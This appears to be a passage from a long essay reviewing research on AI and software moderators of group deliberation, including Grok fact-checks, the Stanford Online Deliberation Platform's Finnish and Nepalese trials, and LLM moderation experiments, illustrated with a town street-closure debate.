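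Users often want support for their position more than a judgment of what is true. *Grok in the Wild* studied 41,735 English-language interactions from later that year (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). Grok acted as a "truth arbiter" in 11.2% of them, as an advocate for a user's position in 19.4%, and as a user's opponent in 12.2%. Requests for support often began with phrases like "isn't it the case that". Mercier and Sperber would expect this, because people who are lazy about defending their views will readily let an AI defend them.

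Grok judges factual questions about as well as professional fact-checkers do. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a test on 188 posts in which Grok's verdicts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers, who often disagreed about what was true, agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. An arbiter can also confirm posts as well as debunk them. In Wack and Warren's own sample, from early 2026, when Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on a post that users had asked about, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, can't display notes that confirm a post is accurate.

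But Grok named or linked a source in only 30.4% of its answers. In most of the others it mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and in 9.8% it offered no evidence. A moderator that held B to the burden-of-proof rule should meet a higher standard of evidence than Grok did.

Getting people to accept an AI's judgments is also a problem. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently. On X, the people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more often Republicans, while those who asked its rival Perplexity were more often Democrats. Each side seems to be choosing its own judge, as Estlund's argument about authority would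 predict. People may have grounds for suspicion. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani and colleagues, 2026) reports that four open models, not including Grok, were more receptive to left-leaning users.

Users also ask Grok questions that facts can't settle. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would choose on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge" because of his cleaner record. The answer depends partly on the candidates' records, but also on how much weight a voter gives each quality. Grok could have set out the records and let the user weigh the qualities.

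Nobody knows how such verdicts would affect a town meeting. Grok replies only when someone calls on it, and half of the replies that Mei and colleagues checked had 20 or fewer views after two days. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations. This may be because its verdicts end arguments, or because people see little point in arguing with a bot.

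If a resident asks the moderator whether A or B is right, it can say that the traffic trial ran during the school holidays and link to the council's dates, which residents who distrust the moderator can check themselves. The moderator should let residents judge whether the safer street is worth the longer journey, because they can't check a verdict on that in the same way.

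## The view that moderators should only share out speaking time

All the standards so far require the moderator to judge what people say, such as whether B has given a reason, whether A has answered her, or whether anyone should check a claim. A fifth standard avoids most of these judgments. The moderator gives everyone an equal chance to speak, keeps the discussion moving and deals with abuse, but leaves participants to decide which arguments are good. In the street debate, A and B have each had a turn, so the moderator has nothing more to do.

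On this view, the residents should weigh the arguments because they have to live with the decision. A moderator that asks B for evidence has already hinted to the group that her remark is weak. The case for restraint is stronger when the moderator is software, because a program that slightly favours A's way of arguing will favour it in every group.

People may also prefer light moderation. In an online experiment in Singapore, *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019), participants on lightly moderated platforms saw the resulting policy as more legitimate, and their partners' claims as more valid, than participants on heavily moderated platforms did. A town that needs residents to accept a decision should care about both results, though the second doesn't show that the claims were actually more valid.

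### Why Deliberative Polling uses neutral moderators

The political scientist James Fishkin introduced Deliberative Polling in the 1990s. Ordinary polls often ask people about issues they have hardly considered. Fishkin wanted to find out what the public would think if it could consider an issue under good conditions, so his method adds a discussion to a poll:

1. Organisers survey a random sample of a few hundred people.
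2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out facts and arguments on both sides.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups and write questions, which experts answer in front of everyone.
4. They take the survey again, and the organisers report how their answers changed.

Fishkin's centre organised more than 50 of these events in person between 1990 and 2017, on subjects including energy policy in Texas and a constitutional change in Mongolia.

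Under this method, moderators have to be neutral because the second survey is meant to record what participants think, and a moderator's hints would influence their answers. According to Gelauff and colleagues, the guidelines tell moderators not to express opinions, add outside information or take a show of hands. Moderators also avoid rephrasing what people say, and they don't look for consensus. Since the group never has to agree, nobody needs to persuade B, and she can give her own answer in the second survey.

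The guidelines even tell moderators not to correct false statements. If a resident wrongly says the clinic shut last year, the moderator stays silent. The risk is limited because the briefing may give the correct information, another resident may know better, and the group can ask the experts. A town that copied only the turn-taking would lose those safeguards.

### How the Stanford platform works

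Events like these are expensive because organisers must pay for travel, a venue and moderator training. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether technology could spread some of the benefits beyond mini-publics to wider society. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Gelauff and colleagues describe in detail, is one attempt to do this.

A room usually holds 8 to 15 people, who talk by video for about an hour. Everyone starts with their microphone off. A participant who clicks "Request to Speak" gets 45 seconds if nobody else is speaking, and otherwise joins a queue that everyone can see. After speaking, they can rejoin at the back. They can also interrupt for 15 seconds if something is urgent, which pauses the speaker's clock. They must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. The platform has no text chat because early tests suggested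 it would distract people from the conversation.

In an hour-long session, instructions take about five minutes and writing questions for the experts takes fifteen. That leaves ten people with four minutes each, or about five full turns. The platform gives everyone an equal opportunity to speak but doesn't ensure equal time, because nobody has to use their turns and one participant can keep talking if nobody else joins the queue. The designers also tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable but harder to follow, and chose the simple queue after testing.

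The software does encourage quiet people to speak. If nobody talks for 20 seconds, everyone sees a prompt. If one person has been silent, typically for three minutes, only that person sees the prompt. The software picks the wording at random from up to 20 texts. Some are general, such as "What are your thoughts on the proposal being discussed?" Others quote the least-discussed argument on the agenda. The software skips some prompts at random so that the designers can compare what people do with and without them.

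The group partly controls the agenda. It typically has three to six items, each with arguments the organisers have approved. Anyone can click "Move On" to start a private vote, which passes if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. In a room of twelve, two people could end an item if only one other person voted. Those already in the queue still get their turn. If the group never votes to move on, the software ends the item once it has run 20% over its time, or on time if it is the last item.

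Dealing with disruption involves more judgment. The software checks a live transcript against a list of banned words and scores it for toxicity, and participants can report each other. If A reported B's remark "you people never think of us" as abusive, the other participants would vote on the complaint. The result would go to a human supervisor, who could send B a message, stop her from speaking for a while or block her permanently. So the platform enforces a standard of respect, but people decide whether someone has broken it.

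By the end of 2025, the platform had hosted 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants each. The largest, in December 2022, was about bullying and harassment in the metaverse. It brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries, who spoke 19 languages and filled 890 rooms over four sessions. Finding and training human moderators for that many rooms would have been very difficult.

### What the Finnish trial found

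The Finnish Citizens' Parliament of November 2023 compared this platform with human moderators. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024) describes how organisers invited 30,000 randomly selected people, of whom 2,333 volunteered, and chose a group of volunteers that broadly matched the population. The 671 people who took part each spent a weekend discussing four citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel costs.

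The organisers assigned people at random to one of three settings. Two hundred people met face to face and 234 met on Zoom, both groups with human moderators, while 237 used the Stanford platform. Everyone received the same briefing and could ask experts questions.

The human moderators were told to step in only if the conversation stalled or if someone dominated it, said nothing or was disrespectful. So the trial compared people and software that followed nearly the same light standard. It can't show how either would compare with a moderator that asked for reasons or raised objections.

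Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, gives the results for each setting. The first four rows show average support before and after the weekend, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last row shows the share of factual questions people answered correctly.

| | Software, online | Human, online | Human, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of drug consumption rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
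| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Guarantee reasonable fuel prices | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish the annual tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |
| Correct answers | 31% → 51% | 32% → 58% | 30% → 54% |

Average opinion moved in the same direction in all three settings. On drug policy, people on the platform moved slightly further than people who talked on Zoom. On fuel prices they moved much less, by 0.4 points compared with 1.4 on Zoom and 1.8 face to face. At the end, people on the platform still leaned slightly towards abolishing the diesel tax, while people who met face to face leaned towards keeping it. A parliament that saw only one of these results could have misjudged what informed citizens wanted.

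Jäske presented these averages before the statistical analysis was complete. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, Herne and Grönlund later concluded that opinions moved slightly further in some settings than in others, but that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall. Their conclusion fits the drug questions better than the fuel questions. Jäske notes that fuel taxation was technical and harder for people to discuss. A human moderator might help more with such a topic, but the trial wasn't designed to test this.

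Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none. When Nesta, a British innovation charity, compared online and in-person workshops, attitudes shifted by similar amounts in both, but Nesta says that its data "doesn't prove the two are identical". Nesta was at least able to show that its experiment could detect a half-point gap in enjoyment on a ten-point scale.

Participants in Finland learned something, as the share of correct answers across all three settings rose from 30% to 56%. It rose even on two questions that the briefing didn't answer, from 29% to 40% on one and from 10% to 25% on the other. People may have learned those answers from the experts, from each other or by looking them up.

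The settings differed more in how people felt about the event. Among those who met face to face, 95% were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93% on Zoom and 83% on the platform. People on the platform were the least likely to feel that others listened to them, that they could say what they really thought, or that others gave reasons for their opinions. They also rated the moderation as less even-handed than the other groups did, which is a difficulty for a standard meant to ensure equal treatment.

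These ratings were still high, with an average of 8.7 out of 10 for even-handedness across all participants. The platform also differed from Zoom in more than its moderator, so people may have disliked the queue or the short turns rather than the lack of a human. The organisers thought the savings justified using the platform. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* quotes Herne, who called automated discussion "considerably less expensive" and a viable way to involve people.

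### The trial in Nepal

A second randomized trial, on agricultural policy, took place in Nepal in May 2025. It again compared the platform with in-person discussion, and 268 people used the platform. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held in Nepal, although there were more problems with the technology.

This trial differed from the earlier one in that the Nepalis on the platform talked by audio only, in a single 90-minute session, and the final phase of the discussion was different. Encouragingly, a simpler version of the platform could work where video calls are less practical, but a short conversation about farming is too little to show whether software does as well as people over a whole weekend. Gelauff, who co-wrote the Nepalese report, and Fishkin, who worked on the Finnish trial, are also both connected with the platform. Their involvement isn't evidence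 of bias, but a trial by researchers with no stake in the platform would be useful.

### What similar opinion shifts can show

These results are good news for anyone who wants to use Deliberative Polling to measure informed opinion. If software and human moderators produce about the same change, organisers can poll far more citizens for the same money. But it is much harder to conclude from these results that the discussions were equally good.

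One difficulty is that everybody read the same briefing and could question experts. If the briefing and the experts' answers changed people's minds, opinions would shift similarly even if the discussion in one setting was poor.

People can also change their minds for bad reasons. Anicker (2023), in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, points out that most studies can't show whether participants learned something or adapted to the majority in their group. Suppose support for closing the street rises by one point in two groups, in one because residents learned that a shuttle bus could take B's mother to the clinic, and in the other because B's neighbours got tired of being outnumbered. The surveys would show the same change in both groups.

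Averages can also miss changes in individuals' views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that studies of polarization typically track changes in a group's average or spread. If A and B persuaded each other and swapped sides, neither figure would change.

To judge the quality of the discussions, researchers would need to check in the transcripts whether people answered each other. The participants' own ratings are weaker evidence, but they bear more directly on quality than the opinion shifts do, and in Finland they favoured the human moderators.

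### How neutral is sharing out time?

Anicker also doubts that moderators only secure fair participation. He thinks researchers too often treat a procedure as a passive means to good discussion, when it may have unintended effects. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who observed that people can't take back what they say in a formal procedure, and that it limits what they can say next. A queue treats speakers equally but can still give an advantage to whoever goes first. If A speaks first and describes the closure as a traffic question, B has to explain why they should be talking about a clinic.

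The prompts have a more direct effect. Suppose the organisers list four arguments for closing the street and four against, but don't think of the clinic. B raises it, and two residents start to discuss it. The software then asks a third resident, who has been quiet, about the loss of parking, the listed argument the group has discussed least. He talks about parking, and the group stops discussing the clinic. The software applied the same rules to everyone, but the organisers' list still moved the discussion away from the clinic.

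The group may have ignored parking because nobody cared about it. In another discussion, the same prompt might get residents to discuss an argument they were avoiding because it was awkward. The software can't tell these cases apart because it only tracks how much the group has discussed each argument. It also can't prompt anyone to discuss an argument that isn't on the list.

The briefing has even more influence because everybody reads it before they talk. Gelauff and colleagues say that structuring a conversation in advance "may not always be recognized as moderation" but reduces the need to intervene later. In Finland, the organisers wrote the briefing with a specialist from parliament's information service. Eight experts checked it, including people from a cannabis association and a car industry information centre. Participants generally considered it balanced but said that the event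 needed the perspective of drug users, among either the participants or the experts. As with the missing clinic, the people whom a policy affects most may know things that neither side's experts mention.

In *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, an earlier summary of the study, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues also hypothesised that opinions would on average become "more progressive". Support for the drug proposals rose and support for cheaper fuel fell, roughly as they predicted. They may simply have known from earlier events how people tend to react to better information. But an opponent of drug consumption rooms could fairly ask whether a different briefing would have moved people the other way. Comparing human moderators with software can't answer that, because all three settings used the same briefing.

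Finally, people with equal time can still have unequal influence. Sanders's point that listeners decide in advance whose word to trust applies just as much when speakers are timed. A can summarise the traffic counts in 45 seconds, especially if A is used to presenting reports. B may need longer to explain what her mother's day looks like now, and someone speaking a second language may need longer still. B can rejoin the queue, but the group may have moved on before her next turn.

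### The defenders' reply

Defenders of this standard can accept that the platform influences discussions, but they would reply that its rules are visible and apply to everyone alike. A can see the queue, the timer and the listed arguments, and knows that B faces the same ones. If the organisers leave out the clinic, anyone can notice and object. Objecting is much harder when a language model decides that B hasn't justified her claim, because nobody knows how it reached that decision or whether it would have treated A the same way.

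This is a strong argument for the queue and the timer. For the same reason, the designers might reasonably prefer a simple queue to one that shares out turns a little more equally. If B waits longer than she would like in a simple queue, she can at least see why.

The argument is weaker when applied to the prompts. They are private, so when the quiet resident brings up parking, the others don't know that the software suggested it. The designers had a good reason for this, since being prompted in front of the group can be embarrassing. They could keep the prompts private and still solve the problem by using only the general texts, which encourage people to speak without suggesting what to say. A town that wanted to draw attention to neglected arguments could show the same reminder to everyone.

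Being able to see the briefing also helps only people who know what is missing from it. B would notice that it doesn't mention the clinic, but the other residents might not, and B may not be in their group. The town could ask people on both sides to check the list beforehand and let each group add arguments during the event. Whether participants should also be able to change the rules is a question about who chooses the standard.

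A rule that applies to everyone can still be harder for some people to follow, as Carstens and Friess argued about software that looks for formal arguments. But a 45-second limit is easier to correct than a biased judgment about what counts as a good reason. Organisers can already change the length of turns and ask participants afterwards whether they had enough time. Because some prompts are randomly skipped, organisers can also test whether suggesting an argument changes what people talk about, which would be hard to test as cleanly with most human moderators.

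## Whether moderation improves discussion, and by which measure

Suppose the town tries an AI moderator for one evening. B speaks for twice as long as she did at the last meeting, A gives two reasons instead of one, and nobody insults anyone. The residents then vote to close the street because of traffic counts taken during the school holidays. Whether the moderator improved the discussion depends on which of these results the residents care about.

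Researchers also have to choose a standard of good discussion before they can run an experiment. Korre and colleagues found many measures of discussion quality in use, from turn-taking and politeness to empathy and persuasion. In *Political Deliberation*, a review of research on small groups, Myers and Mendelberg (2013) distinguish what happens during a discussion from its outcome. A town might value equal speaking time even if it never changes a decision. They also warn against treating a change of opinion as a success in itself, since someone can learn a great deal and conclude that he had been right.

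### Keeping like-minded groups from becoming more extreme

People who discuss a view they share often end up holding a stronger version of it. Social psychologists call this group polarization and explain it in two main ways. Members mostly hear arguments for their own side, and they want the approval of a group that admires strong statements of its view. Six supporters of the closure who meet without B might start by wanting one street closed and finish by wanting five.

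Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, tested whether human moderators and discussion rules could prevent this. Their topic was the status of Swedish, a national language of Finland that most Finns don't speak at home. They surveyed 7,307 Finnish speakers and scored each from 0 (most opposed to Swedish) to 14 (most supportive). They left out people near the middle and put supporters and opponents in separate groups.

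In the experiment, 187 participants talked for two hours in small groups, either face to face or by video. Some were randomly assigned to groups with rules and an active moderator. The rules were to give reasons, listen, show respect and stay open to other views. The moderator enforced them and made sure everyone could speak. In the other groups, a moderator was present but only watched.

Without rules, opponents of Swedish moved from 4.15 to 3.90 on average and supporters from 10.18 to 10.55, so each camp moved towards its own end of the scale. With rules, opponents moved towards the middle, from 4.15 to 4.47, and supporters hardly moved. A later article by three of the same researchers, *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), also concludes that like-minded groups polarized in free discussion but not under deliberative norms. It appears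 to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

The effect was small. Across both camps, opinions became 0.31 points more extreme without rules and 0.16 points less extreme with them, a difference of about half a point on a 14-point scale. The statistical tests treated participants as independent, although people in the same group influence each other, so the result looks more certain than it is. Because Lindell and colleagues tested the rules and the moderator together, the study can't show which of them mattered. If the rules produced most of the effect, a town could give participants a printed copy instead of paying for a moderator.

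The measure also assumes that a more extreme opinion is a worse one. Opponents who heard a good new argument might have had good reason to hold their view more firmly. The experiment is still useful to anyone who wants groups to reach true conclusions, because its results fit Mercier and Sperber's prediction that people who agree won't test each other's arguments. A moderator in these groups was supposed to encourage members to examine their own reasoning and remember that others disagreed.

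An AI moderator can also supply missing arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that monitored a chatroom and introduced arguments nobody had raised. In two randomized experiments, the bot significantly widened the range of arguments, and telling participants that it was an AI made no significant difference. A wider range gives participants more to consider, although they may still ignore the added arguments.

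### Who speaks and who gets heard

Organisers can also judge a moderator by who takes part. The older evidence is thin. Myers and Mendelberg describe an experiment by Matthias Trénel (2009) in which some online groups had trained, active facilitators and others had only basic facilitation. The gap between men's and women's participation was smaller with active facilitation, but every group had some facilitation, so the experiment can't show how either kind compares with none. Myers and Mendelberg also cite a 2008 study in which moderators made low-status participants feel more comfortable and more confident that everyone had had a chance to speak.

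Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, included groups without a moderator. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes in a text chat to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each member knew some facts that others lacked. Some groups had no help, and some saw one message at the start with an instruction to encourage everyone to share what they knew. Others had a sixth participant who moderated without training. In the rest, the moderator was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

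The LLM was best at getting everyone involved. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 47% of groups with a human moderator, 44% of those that saw the message and 39% of those with no help. One likely reason is that the LLM called on people by name. On average, it addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, while the human moderators did so in 25% of theirs. Participants disagreed about whether they liked this. One said it "reminded me to start sharing more", and another felt it "singled me out". On average, they rated the LLM as more distracting than the human moderators, but neither as very distracting.

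AI moderation doesn't always make participation more even. Córdova and colleagues used a moderator that also nudged quiet members, but found that participation was about as unequal with AI as without it. Their groups had only three members and were fairly equal to begin with, so there was less to improve.

Counting contributions also can't show whether anyone listened. Myers and Mendelberg describe measuring equality either by comparing how long people talk or by checking whether a piece of information has the same influence whoever introduces it. Myers took the second approach. He varied whether the member given a piece of information shared the majority's interests, and groups were more likely to ignore the information when it came from a member who didn't.

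B is A's equal by the first measure once she has had as much time, but by the second only if the group takes the clinic as seriously as it would have if A had brought it up. The second measure is much closer to what worried Sanders. Neither Alsobay's team nor Córdova's used it, though it would be easy to add to their experiments. Researchers could give the fact about the clinic to a randomly chosen member and see whether a moderator narrows the gap between members in how often groups act on it.

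### Finding the right answer

Both of those teams used hidden profile tasks, which a group can solve only by sharing what each member alone knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. Groups tend to do badly at these tasks because they spend most of their time discussing what everybody already knows.

In Córdova and colleagues' version, the best of three candidates for a professorship (X, Y and Z) is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Every member sees the same four ratings for each candidate, plus two that nobody else sees. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member can see before the discussion.

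| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All members together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

X is the right choice, but Member 2 has good reason to prefer Y and Member 3 has good reason to prefer Z. They can discover their mistake only by combining their ratings. In the street debate, A might know the traffic counts, B the journey to the clinic and C the bus timetable, and the best plan depends on all three.

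Córdova and colleagues ran the task with 138 groups of three, divided equally among three conditions. In the first, groups had no AI. In the second, each member had a private assistant whose messages nobody else could see. In the third, one AI moderator wrote to the whole group. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for X. Without AI, 32.6% of groups succeeded, compared with 56.5% in each of the two AI conditions. With 46 groups in each condition, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

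That is a large gain, but a group could fail either by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by disagreeing. Córdova and colleagues report how much the AI raised the odds of a unanimous vote, and those odds can be used to calculate how many groups failed in each way.

| | No AI | Private assistants | Shared moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose X | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
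| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The biggest change is in the share of groups that ended in disagreement (bottom row), which was half without AI and less than a fifth with it. Groups that did agree were right about as often with AI (70% with private assistants, 68% with a shared moderator) as without it (65%). If the AI had only made more groups unanimous, and unanimous groups had still been right 65% of the time, about 53% of groups would have succeeded. More agreement alone could therefore account for most of the rise in success from 33% to 57%. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose, from 17% to 25%.

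So most of the improvement came from more agreement. This is a little surprising, because one of the AI's three jobs was to challenge groups that agreed too quickly, and most participants saw it do so. But participants had a financial reason to agree, since each member of a group earned a bonus only if all three members chose X. They also sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement when they had AI.

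These results don't show that the AI only talked people into conformity. The groups it brought to agreement might otherwise have stayed divided, and divided groups may have had harder discussions. If so, helping them to be right as often as other groups was an achievement. The measure also gives no credit to a divided group in which two members chose X, even though a majority vote would have given that group the right answer. Comparing how many individual members chose X in each condition would be the best check, but the paper doesn't report those numbers.

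Some groups also got the right answer without much evidence for it. Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members could tell that X was best from the ratings they held or had seen in the chat. In 15 of the 26 successful groups with private assistants, and 10 of the 26 with a shared moderator, at most one member could. The others may have trusted a colleague who said that X was strong without listing the ratings. An employer would be happy with the result, but if a good discussion gives people justified beliefs, as Biro and Siegel think a good argument should, these groups did less well than their votes suggest.

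The shared moderator did help groups bring out hidden facts. On average, their members revealed 2.3 of the privately held ratings for X, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. But the moderator's instructions listed which attributes each member had been told about, though not the ratings themselves, so it could ask Member 2 about a candidate's funding. A moderator at a town meeting wouldn't have such a list, so in the street debate it wouldn't know to ask B about the clinic.

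### More facts without better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Their moderators didn't know the facts about the cities or who had them. Groups with an LLM moderator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no moderator, while untrained human moderators made no clear difference. Yet 23% of groups with the LLM chose the best city, compared with 31% of those with no moderator and 30% of those with a human. The differences between these percentages are small enough to be due to chance.

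Alsobay and colleagues found that the groups often had the facts they needed. If they had counted up the positive and negative points that members mentioned, 63% of those with the LLM would have chosen the best city, but most of them chose another one.

One explanation is that all five people in this task started with the same mistake, because each person's own facts made the same wrong city look best. They also seem to have given extra weight to facts about that city. In the hiring task, each member's facts favored a different candidate, so every group had someone with a reason to argue for X. Mercier and Sperber think people need this kind of natural opposition.

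The right answer was also easier to recognise in the hiring task. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so they only had to count. Choosing a city meant weighing, for example, friendly residents against humid weather, and a group that cared a lot about the weather wasn't obviously making a mistake.

The moderators also differed. Córdova and colleagues used GPT-5, a newer model, which posted only when it judged that a message would help and could argue against an emerging consensus. GPT-4o mostly posted on a fixed schedule, and its job was to bring people in and track the pros and cons. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human moderators, and left people less time to read and answer each other.

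Finally, the research teams defined success differently. Alsobay and colleagues asked members what their group had decided and counted the majority answer as the group's decision. In 254 of the 281 groups, everyone gave the same answer, so a moderator had little room to improve the results by increasing agreement. The gain in the hiring task came mostly from agreement, so this could explain much of the contrast. An experiment could separate these explanations by testing both moderators on both tasks and reporting individual votes as well as group decisions.

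In the town, a moderator's effect depends a lot on what residents think before they arrive. If most already favour the closure and have never thought about the clinic, they are roughly in the position of the groups choosing a city. A moderator that gets B to speak would bring up the clinic, but the others might still carry on as before. It would probably need to ask them directly what the closure should mean for B's mother. Even then, nobody could score the decision as researchers did in these experiments. Córdova and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their kind of moderator helps when there is no correct answer.

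### Giving better reasons

People who want moderators to ask for reasons need different evidence, about how people argue. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, which tested whether a chatbot could raise a group's score on the Discourse Quality Index. However, the chatbot spoke to people before the discussion, not during it.

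The experiment had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short briefing. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

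- Some talked to a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Its instructions told it to stay neutral.
- Some answered the same three questions in writing, without AI.
- Some watched an unrelated video.

After that they discussed the policy in a text chat with two other people who had done the same activity. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the index than groups that had watched the video, and 61.8% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group (50% would mean no effect). The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had answered the questions in writing. Writing was no better than the video, so the questions alone weren't enough. Having a conversation seems to have mattered, perhaps because the chatbot could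 follow up on a vague answer.

In the street debate, A might tell the chatbot that the trial proved the closure works. The chatbot could ask what A knows about the trial and what A is assuming, and A might realise that the trial took place during the school holidays. The chatbot could then ask how someone who opposes the closure might see it. A would come to the meeting having already thought about people who can't walk far, so B wouldn't have to bring them up.

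In groups whose members disagreed at the start, the chatbot raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the video. In groups whose members were all on the same side, all three activities led to similar scores. That makes sense because people score higher on the index for respecting counterarguments, and those groups had fewer counterarguments.

It is less clear what the chatbot improved. The chatbot groups scored somewhat higher than the video groups on justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to build consensus, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The total score adds the categories together, so several small improvements could produce a clearer overall one. An agonist would object to part of the total because it gives people credit for proposing compromises. A higher score on this index also doesn't show that the reasons were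 true or that anyone's problem was solved.

The scores may also be biased, because Li and colleagues used the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, to run the chatbot and to score the discussions. If participants picked up some of the chatbot's phrasing in seven minutes, and the model gave slightly higher scores to text that sounded like its own, scores would rise even if the arguments were no better. The researchers found its scores consistent with those of a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with human judgements of 108 messages, which makes a large error unlikely. But the second model is also Google's, and the effect is small enough that a slight bias could account for some of it. Human coders who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot could settle this by scoring a larger sample.

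One exploratory result should interest critics such as Sanders and Young. Writing mostly raised the scores of people near the top of the range, who presumably argued well already, while the chatbot raised scores at every level. A seven-minute conversation may therefore give less practised speakers some of the preparation that others get from their education. However, it does this by helping them speak in the way the index rewards, without requiring A to learn anything about how B talks.

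These results support preparing people before they meet, which is different from questioning them in front of others. A chatbot that privately asks B what she knows about the clinic puts much less pressure on her than a moderator that publicly asks her for evidence. Every group member had also done the same preparation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In a real town, many residents would skip the chatbot, and nobody knows whether a group benefits when only one or two members have used it.

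### Treating opponents with respect

*Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (Lisa Argyle and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on AI and respect. Americans argued in pairs about gun control, and in some pairs GPT-3 offered one person rewordings of their messages. Each suggestion restated the other person's point, acknowledged it or made the message more polite, and the user could accept, edit or ignore it.

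If B had been using this assistant, it might have suggested replacing "you people never think of us" with "I know you want a safer street, but I feel that nobody has thought about people like my mother." Argyle and her colleagues found that such suggestions improved the tone of the conversations, people's ratings of them, and democratic reciprocity, a measure of respect for political opponents. People's views on gun control did not systematically change.

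That combination is unusual. People who care about civility would hope for it, and it is also fairly close to Mouffe's aim of turning enemies into adversaries, since the participants respected each other more and still disagreed. Mouffe might be less happy with how it happened, because some of the politeness came from a machine. A participant who believes her partner has acknowledged her point may be reading an acknowledgement written by software. The participants also talked in pairs, so they didn't face much of what makes group discussions difficult, such as being outnumbered.

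Later work gives only partial support. Alsobay and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elijah Claggett, Robert Kraut and Hirokazu Shirado in which an LLM that helped people phrase their messages improved cooperation between members of opposing groups. This suggests the benefit can extend to how people act as well as how they rate a conversation.

Li and colleagues found small effects on attitudes. Just after the seven-minute activity, people who had talked to the chatbot reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them, and a better understanding of their reasons, than people who had answered in writing. Most of these differences had faded by the end of the group discussion, because people in the other conditions had caught up. Talking to actual opponents seems to have given them much of the benefit that chatbot users had gained beforehand.

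In other experiments, by Córdova and colleagues, participants reported about the same level of mutual respect in their groups with and without AI moderation. But the participants were strangers choosing between imaginary professors and had little reason to insult each other, so the task was a poor test of whether a moderator can calm an angry discussion.

Korre and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that unnecessary interventions can increase toxicity, which is a concern because many models intervene far more often than people would. Korre and colleagues also report better results when moderators talk to offenders before punishing them. A moderator could privately ask B what she meant by "you people" and leave her message up.

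### The standards that experiments have hardly tested

No moderator in these experiments was asked to draw out people's stories or keep a conflict open, so two of the five standards have almost no experimental evidence. There is more evidence on sharing out speaking time, because Herne, Grönlund and their co-authors compared automated with human moderation, both online and face to face.

Existing measures are part of the reason. Myers and Mendelberg pointed out in 2013 that even detailed schemes for coding discussions ignored storytelling, although researchers who had studied real groups considered it central. Suppose a moderator encourages B to describe her mother's day, and three other residents respond with their own stories. Coders using the Discourse Quality Index might treat all four stories as mere illustrations and lower the group's score. The moderator would have done what Young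 wanted, but the researchers would conclude that it had made the discussion worse.

A fairer test would randomly assign groups to a moderator that asks for evidence or one that asks for experiences. Researchers could then check whether the group learned of a problem only one member knew about, whether anyone replied to that member, and whether the problem appeared in the final decision. People on both sides of the argument about stories would care about these results. If groups asked for evidence were just as likely to include the clinic in their decision, Young's supporters would have to explain why.

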